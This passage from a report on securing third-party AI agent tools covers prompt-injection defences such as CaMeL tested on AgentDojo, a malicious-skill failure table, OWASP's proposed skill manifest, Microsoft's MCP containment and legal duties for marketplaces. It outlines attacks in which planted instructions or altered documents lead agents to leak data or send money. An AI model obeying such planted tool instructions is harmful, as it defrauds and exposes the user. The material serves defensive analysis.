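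*AutoDojo* (2026) also found strong protection, but sometimes with a large drop in completed tasks. It tested CaMeL and a similar system, DRIFT, with newer models on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. Attack success ranged from 0% to 6.4% across the two systems. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the systems cut the success rate of the standard attacks from 50.4% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 63% to 28%. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because CaMeL has to write a whole program for each task.

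The calendar skill shows why a strict policy blocks useful work. Suppose Ana wants to invite her colleague Carla to a meeting at the time Ben suggested. The time came from a message that Carla never received, so a strict policy would block Ana from including it in the invitation. Ana could approve the exception, which brings back permission prompts, or the policy could let dates and times through without a check. Letting them through is sensible for a calendar, but somebody has to write a similar exception for every kind of tool.

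The loss of usefulness may not be permanent. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a system called Randori came close to perfect security while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent. The result is promising, but simulated tasks have clear goals, and a benchmark can't include all the exceptions people would want in their own mail and calendars.

Some attacks succeed even when the labels are good. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a document that an attacker has changed. The agent sends the money where the document says, as the user asked, and the label correctly shows where the account number came from. Somebody would have to know that the account number was wrong to catch the fraud. The CaMeL paper treats this attack as outside what the system is meant to stop.

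## How could the work be divided for agent tools, and who should be obliged to do it?

The fraudulent payment that CaMeL lets through belongs to one of six kinds of failure that recur with third-party tools. For each kind, one control is best suited to stopping it.

| Failure | Control best placed to stop it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike names | Admission review | The marketplace can compare a new listing with all the others and with publishers' verified identities, while a user usually looks at one page. |
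| Stolen publisher accounts | A second login before each release | The thief's release comes from the right account, so the marketplace needs separate proof that the owner approved it. |
| Changes after approval | A check by the agent at installation | The final files arrive on the user's machine, so that is where something has to compare them with the approved version. |
| Excessive access | A permission manifest that the agent enforces | A reviewer can refuse access the tool doesn't need, and enforcement makes the refusal stick. |
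| Misuse of granted access | Runtime limits tied to the user's task | The access itself is legitimate, so only the task shows that a particular use is wrong. |
| Fraud | Human review, then fast revocation | The tool needs no forbidden access, so a sandbox has nothing to block. |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Checking the downloaded plugin fixed Plugin4Shell in two coding agents, and a second login could have stopped ChainDrop's first releases. There is much less evidence that limits tied to the user's task work.

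A file check can't catch changes to a web page that a skill links to, but an enforced manifest can help. If the manifest lists no outside websites, the skill can't fetch new instructions from one.

### OWASP's list and its proposed manifest

Agent skills have no common manifest that restricts them, and the "allowed-tools" field mostly removes prompts. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security flaws, has proposed a replacement. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) ranks ten risks:

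- Critical: malicious skills and supply chain compromise.
- High: excessive privileges, misleading metadata, unsafe loading of skill files and weak isolation.
- Medium: unsafe or missed updates, poor scanning, lack of oversight within organisations and reuse across platforms.

The ranking is based on the project's judgement rather than on measured harm. "Medium" looks too low for updates, which delivered the malicious code in the Cyberhaven, ShadyPanda and axios attacks. The project is also at an early stage, which OWASP calls incubation.

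The proposed manifest lists the exact files a skill may read or change, the web addresses it may contact, the tools it may call, and whether it may run shell commands. It blocks all other web addresses. It also stops a skill from changing the files where some agents store their identity and memory, because a malicious instruction saved there could remain after the skill is removed.

OWASP wants one format for all agents because skills move between them. If an author copies a skill to an agent that doesn't recognise a restriction, the restriction silently disappears. So do warnings, such as a label marking a skill as destructive.

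The manifest also carries a digital signature and a hash of the whole package, which reveal any later change. In OWASP's example, however, the author's key appears to sign everything in the manifest, including a risk rating and the result of a security scan. A dishonest author could write "low risk" and "pass" and sign both. OWASP does recommend checking the risk rating against the permissions, but it would be safer for the marketplace to sign the scan result.

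ClawHub has proposed signing each skill as the last step of its admission review, after it produces a "skill card" that documents the skill. Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub had not yet implemented signing when they wrote.

### One skill, from manifest to revocation

A manifest can connect admission review with runtime enforcement, and Ana's calendar skill shows how. The numbers and events here are invented.

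1. The author submits version 1.0. The manifest requests access to mail and the calendar, and to no websites, files or shell commands.
2. The marketplace compares the manifest with the skill's contents and runs the skill in a sandbox. It finds a script that uses a shell command to convert time zones. The author removes the script, because the agent can convert the times itself.
3. A reviewer agrees that a calendar skill needs mail and calendar access. The marketplace approves this exact version and signs its manifest.
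4. Ana's agent checks the signature and the hash, then adopts the manifest as its policy for the skill. If the skill tells the agent to run a shell command, the agent refuses.
5. Version 1.1 corrects some wording and requests no new access. Software scans the changes, and the update goes out after a short wait.
6. Version 2.0 adds access to Ana's contacts and to an outside website. It goes back to a reviewer, and Ana has to consent again before her agent installs it.
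7. Soon after version 2.0 comes out, many agents report that they have blocked it from contacting an address outside its manifest. The marketplace suspends that version and tells agents to return to 1.1 while someone investigates.

In step 7, the marketplace should compare each version's alerts with those of the version before it instead of using one threshold for every skill. Suppose 50,000 people use a harmless skill, and on an ordinary day one in a thousand of their agents blocks something because it misread a step. That produces 50 alerts a day. A jump to 2,000 after an update would be good grounds for suspension, but a rise to 60 would not. At the same rate, a skill with 200 users would produce one alert every five days, so ten in a day would be alarming.

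Alerts could reveal what people are working on, so they should contain little more than the skill's hash and the refused action. A rival could also send false alerts to get a skill suspended, which is one reason to have a person investigate before the suspension becomes permanent.

This arrangement catches only behavior that departs from the manifest, so version 1.1 could still leak a confidential email in an invitation without triggering an alert.

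### Microsoft's rules for MCP servers on Windows

Microsoft is building parts of this arrangement into Windows. In May 2025, Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced five conditions that an MCP server would have to meet to appear in a Windows registry:

- The publisher signs the code, so that Microsoft can trace it and revoke it.
- The server has a package identity, which lets Windows recognise it as a particular app.
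- Its tool definitions can't change while it runs.
- It has undergone security testing of the interfaces it exposes.
- It declares the privileges it needs.

Microsoft said these conditions could change. A public preview followed in November. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes how every call between an agent and a registered server passes through a Windows program that checks identity and permissions and keeps a log. In December, the feature reached people who test early versions of Windows, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7344* (2025).

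According to Microsoft's *MCP containment*, a contained server in the preview runs in a separate Windows session under its own account. It can't directly reach Ana's files, passwords, settings or open apps, but it can still use the internet and run programs inside its own session. Its manifest must list its tools, which should make later changes easier to detect. Containment doesn't require security testing, the fourth condition.

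The preview has a large gap in its file permissions. A server declares which of the user's folders it needs and Windows asks the user to approve, but the permission then applies to every server that the same agent uses. If Ana lets a document server read her files, her calendar server, which has an internet connection, can read them too. Reviewing each server's manifest separately would make the servers look safer than they are, because what a server can reach depends on what the other servers have requested. Microsoft had originally promised approvals for each pairing of agent and tool.

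Publishers can also avoid the rules. Origin, a security company, points out that MCP servers don't have to register with Windows. Servers in a simpler package format can't run in containment, and Microsoft's *MCP server overview* says that they stay out of the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". The conditions therefore apply only to publishers who want the benefits of being listed.

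Microsoft has since added a way to contain agents themselves, called Microsoft Execution Containers. A developer or an employer's IT staff lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 announcement, gives the example of a coding agent that may edit a website's code and read the live server's settings, but not change them. The agent can't alter the policy, even if a plugin contains instructions to do so. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) adds that OpenClaw can run inside these containers on Windows, so they could limit skills from ClawHub too.

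| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Windows checks and logs calls to registered MCP servers | Public preview from November 2025 |
| Registered servers run in a separate session | Public preview, with file access shared between an agent's servers |
| Security testing as a condition of listing | Announced in May 2025, but not a condition of containment in the preview |
| Execution Containers | Generally available since October 2026 |
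| Employers' central control of those containers | Due "soon" as of October 2026 |
| Stronger isolation in small virtual machines | On Microsoft's roadmap as of June 2026 |

The fifth row comes from Millward (2026), *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*. General availability lets developers use the containers in finished products but doesn't oblige them to.

### Which duties are law?

Most guidance written specifically for agent tools is voluntary. The binding laws were written for other products, and some fit agent tools badly.

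| Instrument | Legal force | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice for app store operators and developers (2022) | Voluntary | App stores and app developers |
| OWASP's list (2026) | Voluntary | Skill publishers, platforms and users |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Binding, in stages | Mainly commercial makers of software and devices |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Binding | Companies that host other people's content, including marketplaces |
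| Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) | Binding, but gives immunity instead of imposing a duty | Online services that carry other people's content |

The UK code followed a study for the British government, *Literature review on security and privacy policies in apps and app stores* (Furnell, 2021), which found that security practices varied significantly between stores and that some offered apps despite known risks. Under the code, stores should check apps before listing them, give people a way to report malicious ones, and remove an app within 48 hours of confirming that it is clearly malicious. That deadline would have made little difference to the cloned Paperclip skills on skills.sh, because nearly all the delay came before anyone reported them. It is unclear whether a directory of skills counts as an app store under the code.

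The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of its duties on manufacturers. If the notes company sells software in the EU that includes an MCP server, it will have to design the software securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Under the Act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

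Agent tools could fall outside the Act in several ways. The Act defines software as consisting of computer code, so a skill made only of English instructions may not qualify. Free software that nobody supplies as part of a business is exempt. Under the Act's preamble, hosting software in an open repository or package manager doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, which protects registries such as PyPI. The Act is also aimed mainly at careless makers, and a criminal who publishes malware from a throwaway account is unlikely to file a report.

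The Digital Services Act applies more directly to marketplaces. A hosting company must provide a way to report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and doesn't act promptly. Governments can't require hosting companies to monitor everything they host, so the Act doesn't impose admission review. Marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses must collect the sellers' identity details, though marketplaces run by small companies are generally exempt. The largest platforms, including Apple's and Google's app stores, must assess and reduce wider risks from their services.

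In the United States, Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Federal courts relied largely on it to dismiss *Diep v. Apple*, in which a user sued Apple after losing cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app in the App Store. The immunity doesn't cover a company's own statements, so a marketplace that falsely said it had tested every skill could still face a claim. An agent's maker would probably have a weaker case for immunity than a marketplace, because the harm comes partly from what its own product did after reading the skill.

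A European directive extends liability without fault to software put on the market after December 9, 2026. It will help few victims of malicious tools, because the usual harms are stolen money and stolen data. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or invasions of privacy by themselves.

Government work on agent standards is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published a request for information on the security of AI agents. OWASP describes the request as a formal acknowledgement that the governance problem is unsolved, but it places no duty on anyone.

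### Who should carry the duty?

Marketplaces are an obvious choice for vetting tools, because they can compare listings, trace publishers and remove a tool for everyone. One good check also saves thousands of users from making their own. But the workload could overwhelm an open registry. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each of ClawHub's 65,175 listings once, the work would take about 10,900 hours, or roughly six people working for a year. That excludes updates, and it is already far more time than PyPI's volunteers had.

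A marketplace that is liable for every harmful listing would also have reason to turn away unknown authors, so it might exclude students and hobbyists while still admitting large companies. Authors could then share skills through code repositories or direct links, where nobody reviews them. A lighter duty to act quickly on credible reports would avoid much of this. It also targets a failure that has already happened, when ClawHub kept offering a malicious skill after JFrog had publicly described it.

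A duty on the agent's maker would protect users wherever a tool came from, because the maker decides whether the agent checks a plugin's hash, enforces a manifest and obeys a revocation. Only the agents' makers could fully fix Plugin4Shell, for example. There are also far fewer agent makers than tool authors, and the largest can afford the work.

Agent makers have good objections to a legal duty to enforce limits on tools. Strict limits can stop useful work, and a maker can't know what every tool is for. Some agents are open-source projects with little money. The duty could also give a large company an excuse to block rival marketplaces in the name of security, as Epic accused Apple of doing. The law could reduce that risk by requiring the agent to enforce limits on every tool without letting its maker choose which marketplaces people use.

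Tool authors know best what their tools need, so they should have to declare it accurately. OWASP would have them sign every skill, request only necessary permissions and disclose what data they collect. These duties could take a hobbyist little effort. Anyone can create a signing key for free, and a language model can draft a manifest for the author to check, as Bühler and colleagues showed with MCP servers. Proving a legal identity is a much greater burden, especially for people who contribute anonymously. Duties on authors mainly help against carelessness, because they don't restrain an author who intends to steal.

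Only employers can judge whether a tool should handle their customers' records. Those subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already have to protect the personal data they control, no matter who wrote the tool. OWASP recommends that employers approve each skill before installation, keep an inventory with version numbers, and remove a departing employee's skills, which might otherwise keep running with that person's access. Software for this is becoming common. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in its management service since May, though registering an agent doesn't limit what it can do. Small employers may have nobody to do this work, and an employer's duty doesn't protect Ana at home.

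On this evidence, the agent's maker should carry the main legal duty, because the other parties' work has little effect if the agent ignores it. A marketplace's duty should grow with its size and revenue, so volunteer registries would mostly have to respond to reports. The companies whose agents depend on those registries could pay for the scanning.
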